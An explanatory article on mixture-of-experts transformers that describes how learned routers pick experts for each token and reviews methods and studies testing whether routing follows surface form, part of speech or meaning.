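# What learned routers group together in transformers that send each token through a subset of modules

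## How a router sends a token to a few modules

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. In an ordinary transformer, every piece of text, or token, passes through every part of the network. Some transformers also contain a router, a small learned component that sends each token through only a few of the modules. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, whose modules are feed-forward networks called experts. A router can also choose among attention heads or whole layers. Anyone who has a model's weights can record which experts the router picks for each token. The tokens sent to one expert might share a spelling, a part of speech or a meaning, or they might share nothing that a person would recognise.

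### Tokens, hidden states and layers

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For example, "humanities" may become "human" and "ities". Each token in the model's vocabulary has a fixed number, its token ID. The model looks up the ID in a table and retrieves an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same every time the token occurs.

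This list, or vector, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank" has one embedding, but after a few layers its hidden state in a sentence about rivers can differ a lot from its hidden state in a sentence about loans.

Each layer has two stages. First, attention lets a token take in information from other tokens in the text. Then the feed-forward network, two or so large matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, transforms each token's vector separately. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) explains that the vector already contains the relevant context when the token reaches this second stage. The router receives the vector at the same point, so its choice of modules could depend on either the token's identity or its context.

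### One layer, step by step

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention stage and replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, that have the same shape but separate weights. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when the mixture was the whole model. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the layer, which sits inside a larger network and chooses experts separately for each position in the text. The paper used LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence, rather than transformers. In one comparison, its largest model had 4,096 experts and ran four of them per input. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 24% lower than that of models that used about the same computation but had no extra experts to choose from.

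The router is usually one matrix with a row for each expert, and each row is as long as the hidden state. To score an expert, the layer multiplies its row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the expert's router logit. With W for the matrix and x for the hidden state, the whole list of logits is

h = W x

Top-k selection then keeps the k highest logits and drops the rest. A function called softmax turns the survivors into gate weights, by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Each selected expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their gate weights gᵢ:

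y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Finally, the layer adds y to the hidden state. It saves computation by not running the unselected experts for this token.

For example, if a token's hidden state is (2, 1) and the router's rows for four experts are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the logits are 2, 1, 3 and −2. With k = 2, the layer selects the third and first experts. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² is about 7.4, their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the third expert turns (2, 1) into (4, 0) and the first turns it into (0, 2), the weighted sum is (2.92, 0.54). Adding this to the original hidden state gives the layer's output, (4.92, 1.54).

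Each row of the router is in effect a direction, and a hidden state scores highly on the rows it points along. Doubling the hidden state to (4, 2) selects the same experts but shifts their weights to 0.88 and 0.12. Near a tie, a tiny change can alter the selection. For example, (1.05, 0.95) goes to experts 3 and 1, while (0.95, 1.05) goes to experts 3 and 2. Shazeer and colleagues called such jumps "theoretically scary" but had seen no harm from them in practice. They matter more to someone reading the routes afterwards, because a list of selected experts doesn't show how close the choice was.

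Developers use different formulas for the weights. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a layer that applies softmax to all the logits before selecting modules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a layer that instead uses a sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. The layer then rescales the selected scores so that they add up to one. Here is the toy case under all three rules.

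| Expert | Row | Logit | Weight, softmax after selection | Weight, softmax before selection | Weight, rescaled sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules select the same two experts because each function increases with the logit, but they weight those experts differently. A gap between logits that produces a strong preference under the first rule produces a nearly even split under the third, so gate weights from different models are not directly comparable, even when the selections are.

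### Why training needs load balancing

The router starts with arbitrary weights and learns together with the rest of the model, through the same small corrections that reduce the model's prediction error. Each token's corrections reach only the experts that the router selected for it. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to choose the same few experts for everything, because the favoured experts trained faster, did better and so attracted more tokens. The neglected experts are then wasted capacity. The imbalance also slows the hardware, since developers of large models spread the experts over many chips, and the other chips must wait for the one with the busiest experts.

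Load balancing discourages this collapse during training. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. They summed each expert's gate weights over a batch of examples and penalised the squared ratio of the sums' standard deviation to their mean. This squared ratio is 0 if four experts collect 25 units each, and 1 if two collect 50 each and the other two collect nothing. They added a second penalty to even out the number of examples per expert, because one expert can reach the same sum with a few large weights as another does with many small ones.

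A penalty of this kind competes with the model's real task, and DeepSeek-AI warns that too large a penalty harms performance. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mainly uses a different method, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). The layer adds a number called a bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, but it still computes the gate weights from the original scores. After every training step, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underloaded ones.

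In the toy case, the sigmoid scores of the four experts are 0.88, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.12. If expert 1 has been receiving too many tokens and expert 2 too few, their biases might be −0.1 and +0.1. Adding these biases gives expert 1 a score of 0.78 and expert 2 a score of 0.83, so the router selects experts 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 3, even though the hidden state and the router matrix haven't changed. A researcher who recomputes such a model's routes from its logits alone will get some of them wrong. Balancing can also send similar tokens to different experts, which makes it harder to interpret the set of tokens an expert receives.

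The bias method balances well. In one comparison in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, an imbalance score fell from 0.937 with the older penalty to 0.027 with the bias, while perplexity hardly changed (9.604 against 9.599). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very weak balance penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, although people sometimes say it has none. DeepSeek-V3's successor does the same. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has moved on to another method. Its announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes "Quantile Balancing", which calculates the allocation of tokens directly from the distribution of router scores, without step-by-step adjustment.

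### Where the router has no say

Many current models also contain shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, their purpose is to reduce redundancy by holding knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts need not each keep a copy. The layer adds the shared experts' output to the weighted sum. A record of routes does not include shared experts, so the same weights may have done much of the processing for two tokens that have no routed expert in common.

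Some layers have no router. In the design that DeepSeek-V3 inherited, the layer just after the embedding is dense, with one ordinary feed-forward network for all tokens. Kimi K3 has one dense layer out of 93. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model in which every layer has experts, but the first three layers assign them with a hash function, a fixed rule based on the token ID. In those layers, the same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the context. A study that included them would find perfect grouping by surface form there, but that grouping would come from the hash function and not from a learned router.

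### What the developers do and do not decide

Developers set the number of experts, the value of k and the balancing method, but in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model they do not assign a subject to any expert. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) describes the experts as subdivisions of a feed-forward network, made for efficiency. Any grouping of tokens develops as the router and the experts train together. Some researchers deliberately train separate experts on separate domains and combine them afterwards, but Antoine and colleagues exclude those models because people chose the groupings in advance.

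The word "expert" can mislead. *DeepSeek-V4* also uses it for complete models that DeepSeek-AI trained separately on mathematics, coding and other fields and then used as teachers for the final model. Those models do specialize in subjects, but they are unrelated to the experts inside a layer. Each layer has its own pool of experts, as Deng notes, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next.

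The number of routed experts per layer has grown a lot in a short time. The six models that Antoine and colleagues examined in 2024 had between 8 and 64. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, had 8 and selected 2 for each token. The figures below for 2026 come from the developers' own documents: *DeepSeek-V4*, Kimi's model card for K3, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 688 billion parameters. The figures for Kimi K2 come from a wiki page, AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*.

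| Model | Year | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Share selected | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 43 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 61 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so its layers presumably have the same dimensions as K3's.

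Part of the growth in the number of experts comes from reducing the resources each one needs. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a layer that compresses the hidden state before the experts process it, from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 in the test models. NVIDIA used the freed resources to increase the number of experts from 128 to 512 and the number selected for each token from 6 to 22. The version with more experts did better on every group of tasks in the comparison. Kimi K3 uses a variant of this design.

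The more sets of experts a router can choose from, the less likely two tokens are to share a set by chance. Mixtral's router can pick only 28 different pairs of experts in a layer, so two unrelated tokens will often get the same pair. Kimi K3's router has about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16, so two tokens with an identical set are unlikely to match by coincidence. But exact matches may also be too rare to be of much use, and researchers studying such a model have to work with partial overlap.

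### Why people read the routes

Language models compute mostly with long vectors whose individual entries have no obvious meaning. Mixtral's hidden states contain 4,096 numbers for each token at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 numbers per token. A token's route can be recorded with just two expert numbers per layer, or 64 in all. Antoine and colleagues therefore treat the routers as ready-made probes. A probe is normally a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as part of speech, from a model's internal states. A router is already part of the model, and it sorts tokens into a small number of bins that determine which weights process them.

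There was also a theoretical reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect routers to group tokens in ways people would recognise. Lasy and colleagues explain that if mixture-of-experts models work well because their experts specialise, it seems natural that a person could name the specialities, such as medical text or mathematics. But training rewards an expert only for being useful, and an expert can be useful for a set of tokens that no person would think to group together.

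## How to tell what a router groups together

Recording which tokens a router sends to each expert is easy, but finding out what those tokens have in common is harder. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model with 64 experts per layer, and lists the tokens for which certain experts are the router's top choice. In a sample of web text, one expert in layer 7 was the top choice for every "Sunday", "Tuesday", "Thursday" and "Christmas". The router may be grouping these particular strings whatever the surrounding text, certain nouns, or words to do with dates and events, and the list fits all three explanations.

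### Three kinds of grouping

A router groups by surface form if the token ID alone determines which experts process the token. Every "bank" then goes to the same experts, whatever sentence it appears in.

A router groups tokens by part of speech if different words with the same part of speech, such as two nouns, share experts more often than expected by chance, and if a word's experts change when its part of speech does. For example, "bank" is a noun in "the bank" and a verb in "you can bank on her".

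A router groups by meaning if words with related meanings share experts more often than unrelated words of the same part of speech do. Such a router must also send "bank" to different experts when it means a riverbank and when it means a financial institution, although it is a noun in both cases.

A real router can do all of this to some degree, and differently in different layers. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a grouping remains when they hold the other properties fixed.

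It is difficult to tell whether a router responds to token identity, part of speech or meaning, because these properties usually go together. Most words have one usual part of speech. In the sample that Antoine and colleagues used, guessing each word form's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. The occurrences of a word also tend to have related meanings. A router that responded only to token IDs would send every "kitchen" to the same experts, and nearly all of those tokens would be nouns with related meanings. Small word classes are especially misleading. English has few determiners, and "the" and "a" make up a large part of their occurrences. If those two tokens happen to share an expert, that expert will seem to specialize in determiners.

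### What to record

In the earlier toy case, four experts have logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2, and the layer selects two. A researcher can record all the logits, the selected set (experts 1 and 3) or only the top expert (expert 3). The sequence of selections across all layers is the token's expert path.

The logits are the fullest record, because they include the router's scores for experts that never ran. The selected set shows which experts processed the token, but it doesn't show near-ties. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) point out in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that rounding and small variations in hardware can flip these. This may not matter much in practice, since Antoine and colleagues found almost identical routes when they ran Mixtral at different numerical precisions.

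A token's top expert is the easiest record to read, but it leaves out the other experts that contributed. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested how much the top expert accounts for in DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model that selects 6 of 64 routed experts and also has two shared experts. At each layer, they compared the hidden state after adding only the top expert's output with the hidden state after adding the output of all six. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, reached 0.95 in some layers. When they ran the model with one routed expert per token, its perplexity rose by only about 5%. They conclude that a single expert closely approximates the full set.

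The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because both vectors contain the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose this hidden state is (10, 10), the top expert adds (1, 0), and all six experts together add (0, 1). The results, (11, 10) and (10, 11), have a cosine similarity of 0.995 even though the additions are at right angles. The perplexity result is more convincing because it depends on what the model predicts, but a small rise could also mean that the routed experts as a whole matter little for these texts. A run with no routed experts would separate the two explanations.

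The top expert seems to be enough for some purposes. Antoine and colleagues trained probes to predict part of speech from expert paths, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points when they used only the top expert at each layer. Using only the top expert is riskier in models that weight their selected experts almost equally, as the rescaled sigmoid did in the toy case (0.52 against 0.48).

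### Counting tokens and categories

The simplest way to study an expert is to list its tokens. A list ranked by raw counts would often start with "the" and the comma, because they are so common everywhere. *OLMoE* instead ranks tokens by the share of their occurrences that reach the expert:

share(x, E) = occurrences of token x sent to expert E / all occurrences of x

With 64 experts, the chance level is 1/64 (1.6%) if only each token's top expert is counted, and 8/64 (12.5%) if all eight selected experts are. The lists leave out tokens that occur fewer than ten times, because a rare token can reach 100% by luck.

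The same formula works for the token that the model predicts next. One expert in layer 7 mostly receives opening brackets. The predicted next tokens with the highest shares for this expert include "such", "see", "which" and "including", so it may have more to do with starting an aside than with the bracket character, which the input tokens alone would not suggest.

Neither list shows whether context affects routing. To get descriptions of experts that account for context, Lasy and colleagues use examples of the same token both in contexts that activate the expert and in contexts that don't, so a description that only named the token wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

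Instead of starting from an expert, a researcher can start from a category such as verbs. Antoine and colleagues rank the experts in a layer by how many verbs each one receives, take the top k, and calculate

specialization = selections of the category's k favourite experts / all selections for the category

If the router spread verbs evenly over N experts, this figure would be k/N, which is 25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE. But uneven use of the experts can also raise it above that level. Suppose a layer has four experts, selects one per token, and sends them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens in every category. The favourite expert for verbs receives 40% of verbs, well above the 25% chance level, but it also receives 40% of nouns. A fairer baseline is the share of all tokens that those favourite experts receive.

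Antoine and colleagues also compare the mix of categories that each expert receives with the mix in the whole corpus. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(E) = Σ p(c | E) log( p(c | E) / p(c) ), summed over the categories c

Here p(c) is the category's share of the corpus and p(c | E) is its share of the expert's tokens. If a corpus is half nouns and half verbs, an expert that receives the same mix scores 0. An expert that receives 90% nouns scores 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. This measure does account for some experts receiving more tokens than others, because it uses only the proportions within each expert. But it has no upper limit, and Antoine and colleagues say it is hard to know what counts as a large value. An expert with few tokens can also get a high score by chance.

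### Overlap between two tokens

Expert overlap compares two tokens directly. If A and B are their sets of selected experts, then

overlap = experts in both A and B / experts in A or B

The value is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The chance level is the overlap expected between two unrelated sets. If a layer selects 8 of 256 experts, each expert in set B has an 8/256, or 1/32, chance of also being in set A, so the expected number of shared experts is 8 × 1/32 = 0.25. The two sets together then contain an average of 16 − 0.25 = 15.75 distinct experts, which gives an expected overlap of about 0.25/15.75, or 0.016. (The exact average is 0.017, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.) About 77% of unrelated pairs share no expert at all.

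In general, the expected number of shared experts is k²/N. The table gives exact averages for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Model | Experts selected | Expected shared experts | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
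| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 0.29 | 0.009 |

An overlap of 0.18 is what chance would give in Mixtral, but it is more than ten times the chance level in Qwen3.5. To compare such models, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, rescale the number of shared experts:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The overlap expected by chance then scores 0, and identical sets score 1. In Mixtral, which selects two experts per token, two tokens that share one expert score (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or 0.33. In a layer that selects eight of 256 experts, two tokens that share four score (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48, because sharing half the selected experts is less likely by chance there.

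These chance levels all assume that the router uses every expert equally often. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, found a large exception when they ran Qwen3.5 on a single coding task. At layer 14, the router selected one expert for 67% of tokens, so two unrelated tokens would both use that expert about 45% of the time (0.67²). Even if the router used the other 255 experts equally, the expected number of shared experts would be 0.66 instead of 0.25, and the expected overlap would be about 0.043. They measured an overlap of 0.223 between different tokens at this layer and describe it as 14 times the random level, but it is at most about five times the corrected level.

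*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compares whole texts by counting how often each text uses each expert and taking the cosine similarity of two texts' counts. The similarity expected by chance is above 0. If load balancing made every text use all experts equally, any two texts would have a similarity of 1, even if their individual tokens took completely different routes.

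### Mutual information and probes

Mutual information measures how much knowing a token's expert reduces the uncertainty about its category:

I(E; C) = Σ p(e, c) log( p(e, c) / (p(e) p(c)) ), summed over experts e and categories c

Here p(e, c) is the share of routing that goes to expert e from tokens of category c. If expert and category are independent, p(e, c) equals p(e) × p(c), so every logarithm and the total are 0.

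A value above 0 can arise in several ways, and Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show how to check for some of them. They trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four layers. They sorted test words into three categories: mostly irregular forms such as "became", regular grammatical forms, and words that mark or introduce clauses. In layer 5, the mutual information was 0.115, about a tenth of the maximum for three equal categories (ln 3, or 1.10). They compared it with these baselines:

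| Condition | Mutual information at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Category labels shuffled between sentences | 0.0003 |
| Experts chosen at random | 0.002 |
| Router frozen at its initial random weights while the rest of the model trains | 0.027 |
| Trained router | 0.115 |

The frozen router's value is nearly a quarter of the trained router's. A random matrix still sends similar hidden states to the same experts, so some grouping appears even if the router learns nothing. Gopinath and colleagues measured a value of 0.124 with the language held fixed, so the router was not only separating English from German.

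Token identity is harder to rule out. The researchers' 3,000 English examples of conjunctions such as "because" contain only 21 different words, so a router that responded only to token IDs could still score well. Shuffling labels between sentences doesn't test for this, because it also breaks the link between word and category. A stricter test would shuffle labels between words, so that every "because" still has the same label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated category from token identity and frequency. When they divided English words by frequency and compared irregular with regular forms, the value was 0.015 for frequent words and 0.226 for rare ones, a difference that would not show in a single average.

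*Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies mutual information to meaning. A separate language encoder sorts tokens into clusters, and the calculation compares each token's cluster, G, with its top expert, E. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives a value between 0 and 1:

normalized I = 2 I(G; E) / (H(G) + H(E))

The entropy H measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the clusters or experts. The calculation then subtracts the average result obtained by shuffling the expert assignments within each layer. Shuffling doesn't change how many tokens each expert has, so this baseline accounts for some experts being more popular than others. Four routers scored between 0.0006 and 0.143. The quality of the clusters depends on the encoder, though, and if it groups repeated words together, some of the score will again reflect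 surface form.

A probe can combine information from many layers. Antoine and colleagues trained theirs on two thirds of the tokens in their sample and tested it on the rest. Because they divided the sample token by token, the same word could appear in both parts. The probe could therefore learn that the usual path of "kitchen" belongs to a noun, then label the same word correctly in the test. This is plausible because Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small network to identify tokens from their expert paths in gpt-oss-20b, and its first guess was right 63.1% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 201,000. Keeping all occurrences of a word in the same part of the sample would prevent this shortcut. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the path. To find out whether the model's output depends on that information, researchers have to change the path.

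### Three controlled comparisons

The most direct way to separate the kinds of grouping is to compare tokens that differ in one respect. In most current language models, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the context has to come before the word. Comparing "The bank was muddy" with "The bank was robbed" would be useless, because the model has processed the same text when it reaches "bank" and the routes must match. The table shows whether the last words of the phrases below match in each respect.

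| Phrases | Surface form | Part of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the muddy river bank" / "the grassy river bank" | same | same | same |
| "the muddy river bank" / "the central bank" | same | same | different |
| "take the cheque to the bank" / "take the cheque and bank" | same | different | related |
| "the muddy river bank" / "the muddy river shore" | different | same | related |
| "the muddy river bank" / "the muddy river boat" | different | same | different |

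**The same token in different contexts.** If a router groups tokens only by surface form, it should send "bank" to the same experts in every context. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared "muddy river bank" with "The central bank" in a model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. The model selects four experts in each of three successive steps. The two "bank" tokens shared one, one and two of their four experts, or 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3% of all the experts selected for either token. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the routing is "genuinely semantic".

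Context clearly mattered, but the comparison has no control pair in which the word keeps the same sense, such as "muddy" and "grassy" river banks. Any change in the preceding words might have changed the experts just as much. Chance overlap in this model is only about 0.2%, so the two tokens still shared far more experts than unrelated tokens would. Olson and colleagues included the control by using about 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a word has either the same sense or different senses, and comparing the average overlap of the two groups. A difference in averages need not hold for each pair. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, made the same comparison in Switch Transformer, an earlier Google model, and found that some words had similar routes despite having different senses.

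An expert may seem to specialize in science only because scientific texts use certain words. Comparing domains using only the tokens they share can separate topic from vocabulary. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does this for neurons, the individual units inside experts. In OLMoE, the neurons selected for different domains overlapped by 23.68% with all tokens included and by 48.24% with only the tokens that occur in every domain. So vocabulary explains part of the difference between domains, but the selected neurons still differ somewhat when the tokens are the same.

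**Different tokens in the same context.** If "bank" and "shore" share experts after "the muddy river", surface form cannot be the reason. Hayashi and colleagues had Qwen3.5 write hundreds of programs from one prompt, and lined up programs that compiled to identical instructions. The average expert overlap was 0.649 where the tokens matched and 0.179 where they differed, which is still about eleven times what chance would produce if all experts were used equally. But tokens in the same context also share a topic, a grammatical position and all the preceding text. To isolate the effect of meaning, the overlap between "bank" and "shore" has to exceed the overlap between "bank" and "boat", which fits the same position.

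**Different words of the same class.** If a router groups by part of speech, "bank" should share more experts with unrelated nouns than with verbs. The words compared need to be about equally common, because function words such as "the" and "were" are among the most frequent in English, and a router that sorted by frequency would seem to sort by grammar. Ternovtsii and Bilak matched 15 pairs of function words and content words whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares the distances within each group with the distances to the other group and ranges from −1 to 1. The score was between 0.18 and 0.46 across the layers and higher than chance in all of them, so frequency cannot explain the separation. Meaning still might, because function words and content words differ in their kind of meaning as well as in their grammar.

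## Grouping by surface form

Several studies of models trained between 2021 and 2024 concluded that routers group tokens mostly by surface form. On this view, a token goes to the same experts regardless of context, and an expert that seems to specialize in a subject is just receiving the tokens typical of that subject. Later work has weakened this claim, but token identity is still one of the best predictors of a token's route.

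### Token lists and fixed tables

In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with one expert layer halfway up a stack of 24 ordinary layers. The expert layer had 128 experts and sent each token to one of them. The researchers then listed the input tokens each expert received most often. Here are some of their lists.

| Expert | Most frequent input tokens |
|---|---|
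| 5 | year, years, billion, million, tonnes |
| 36 | business, bank, financial, science, school |
| 43 | Bank, Development, full stop, Construction, Plant |
| 72 | is, was, be, been, were |
| 125 | his, 's, its, their, our |
| 126 | said, says, means, noting, out |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the model assigns experts mainly on "fairly superficial signals", but most of these lists would also fit a grouping by part of speech or by meaning. The best evidence for surface form is that "bank" and "Bank", which have different token IDs, appear under different experts. This is not conclusive, because the capitalized word mostly occurs in names and so has different contexts. The published lists cover only 21 of the 128 experts. Lewis and colleagues say that for many of the others, the choice depends on longer context and is harder to display.

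If routers respond mainly to the token itself, a model might not need a learned router. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router with a fixed table that assigns each token ID to one expert. The expert still processes the hidden state, so context affects its output but not the choice of expert. They trained models on Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in one layer, and measured perplexity (lower is better).

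| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No choice (one ordinary feed-forward network) | 24.90 |
| Learned router that reads the hidden state | 23.65 |
| Learned router that reads only the token ID | 23.43 |
| Fixed table, tokens assigned to balance the load | 23.16 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Fixed table, by the previous token | 24.16 |

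The fixed table did better than the learned router, which suggests that a router can sort by token ID without harming the model. However, the learned router was slightly better with 16 experts in each of five layers (23.00 against 23.21) and on a Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens. These were small models, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes using a fixed table in the first three layers of a very large one.

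A table that assigned similar tokens to the same expert performed worse than one that assigned tokens at random. Roller and colleagues suspect that experts are most useful for making fine distinctions between similar tokens, and that similar tokens therefore need different experts. If so, the groups of similar tokens listed in *BASE Layers* may not help the model. They may be a by-product of routing, since routers give similar scores to similar hidden states.

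### The OpenMoE study

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for grouping by surface form. Its main model has 8 billion parameters and 24 layers. Every sixth layer contains one shared expert and 32 routed experts, and the router selects two of the routed experts for each token. The researchers sorted text into categories in several ways and plotted how each category's tokens spread over the experts.

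Tokens from different domains, such as books, code and Wikipedia, spread almost evenly across the experts, but expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books.

**Programming language.** Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python showed no significant differences, although the first two are much rarer than the others.

**Natural language.** The differences were clearer in a collection of TED talks in 12 languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14. The talks were translations of one another, so their topics cannot explain this. Xue and colleagues point out that their tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 256,000, usually gives different languages different token IDs. That could explain why the two forms of Chinese, which share many characters, have similar routes. It less obviously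 explains the match between Japanese and Korean, whose scripts have little in common.

**Position.** Some experts received more tokens at certain positions in the text, and neighbouring positions tended to have similar experts.

Tokens were most concentrated in particular experts when grouped by token ID. The token "ed" went overwhelmingly to a few experts, although it can end many words, such as "preferred" and "led". So did "an", which can be a word, as in "an apple", or the start of "another". Xue and colleagues call this pattern context-independent specialization. To check that it was not peculiar to a few examples, they calculated how unevenly each token ID with more than 128 occurrences was spread over the experts. Token IDs were spread more unevenly than positions.

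"An" is better evidence of grouping by surface form than "ed". The contexts of "ed" vary, but it usually marks a past tense or a participle, so a router that grouped tokens by grammar could also send most occurrences of "ed" to the same experts.

Xue and colleagues also listed the ten most frequent tokens for each expert. "Can", "will" and "would" all appear under expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" under expert 30. Such groups are compatible with context-independent routing. Words with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings in training, so even a router given only the embeddings would often send those words to the same experts.

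The lists show that the token ID alone does not determine the route. If it did, each token would reach exactly two experts, but the line break is among the ten most frequent tokens for about three quarters of the 32 experts. Xue and colleagues claim only that routing depends "predominantly" on token IDs.

Expert 21 received an unusually large share of mathematical and coding text. Its most frequent tokens include "=", "and" and the line break, and Xue and colleagues attribute its apparent speciality to these tokens being especially common in mathematics and code. They did not test this explanation by removing the tokens and checking whether the preference for mathematics disappeared.

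### When routes settle

Xue and colleagues saved a copy of their model after every 200 billion tokens of training. The distributions of the tokens "ed" and "an" over the experts were almost identical in all the copies, even though the training task had changed and the share of code had been greatly reduced. They suggest that routing reinforces itself because, once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to a different expert increases the prediction error, and training reverses the change.

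Since the first copy dates from after 200 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of the way through training, it cannot show how early the routes settled. *OLMoE* examines earlier copies and measures router saturation, the average share of a token's final experts that the router already selects at an earlier time t:

saturation(t) = experts selected both at time t and at the end / k, averaged over all tokens

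If five of the eight experts a router selects for a token are the same as at the end of training, the token's saturation is 5/8, or 62.5%. Random selection would give 12.5% in OLMoE. After 1% of training, saturation had reached about 60% in some layers, and after 40% it had reached about 80%. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) applied the same measure to another family of models and found a sharp rise within the first few thousand steps. Most layers passed 70% by the middle of training.

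Saturation is a stricter test of stability than the comparison in *OpenMoE* because it tracks whether each occurrence of a token keeps the same experts during training. Individual occurrences of "ed" could change experts without changing the overall distribution that *OpenMoE* compares. Neither result shows that context is irrelevant, because a router that relied heavily on context could also settle early and then keep sending each token in a given text to the same experts.

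*OLMoE* reports that routing settled much more slowly in the first layer than in any other. This is surprising if routes depend mainly on token identity, because the first layer is closest to the embeddings. *OLMoE* links this slow settling to load balancing, which other researchers had found to converge slowly in the first layer. The embeddings are also still changing early in training, which could move tokens between experts.

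### Other models and the upcycling explanation

Xue and colleagues repeated their token plots on two other models. DeepSeekMoE showed the same strong concentration by token ID as OpenMoE, but Mixtral did not. Their explanation is that Mistral AI probably made Mixtral by upcycling, which means copying the feed-forward networks of a trained ordinary model to create the experts. The experts would then start out nearly identical, so it would matter less which one a token reached. The hidden states would also contain a lot of information about context by the time the router began to learn, so its choices would depend less on token identity.

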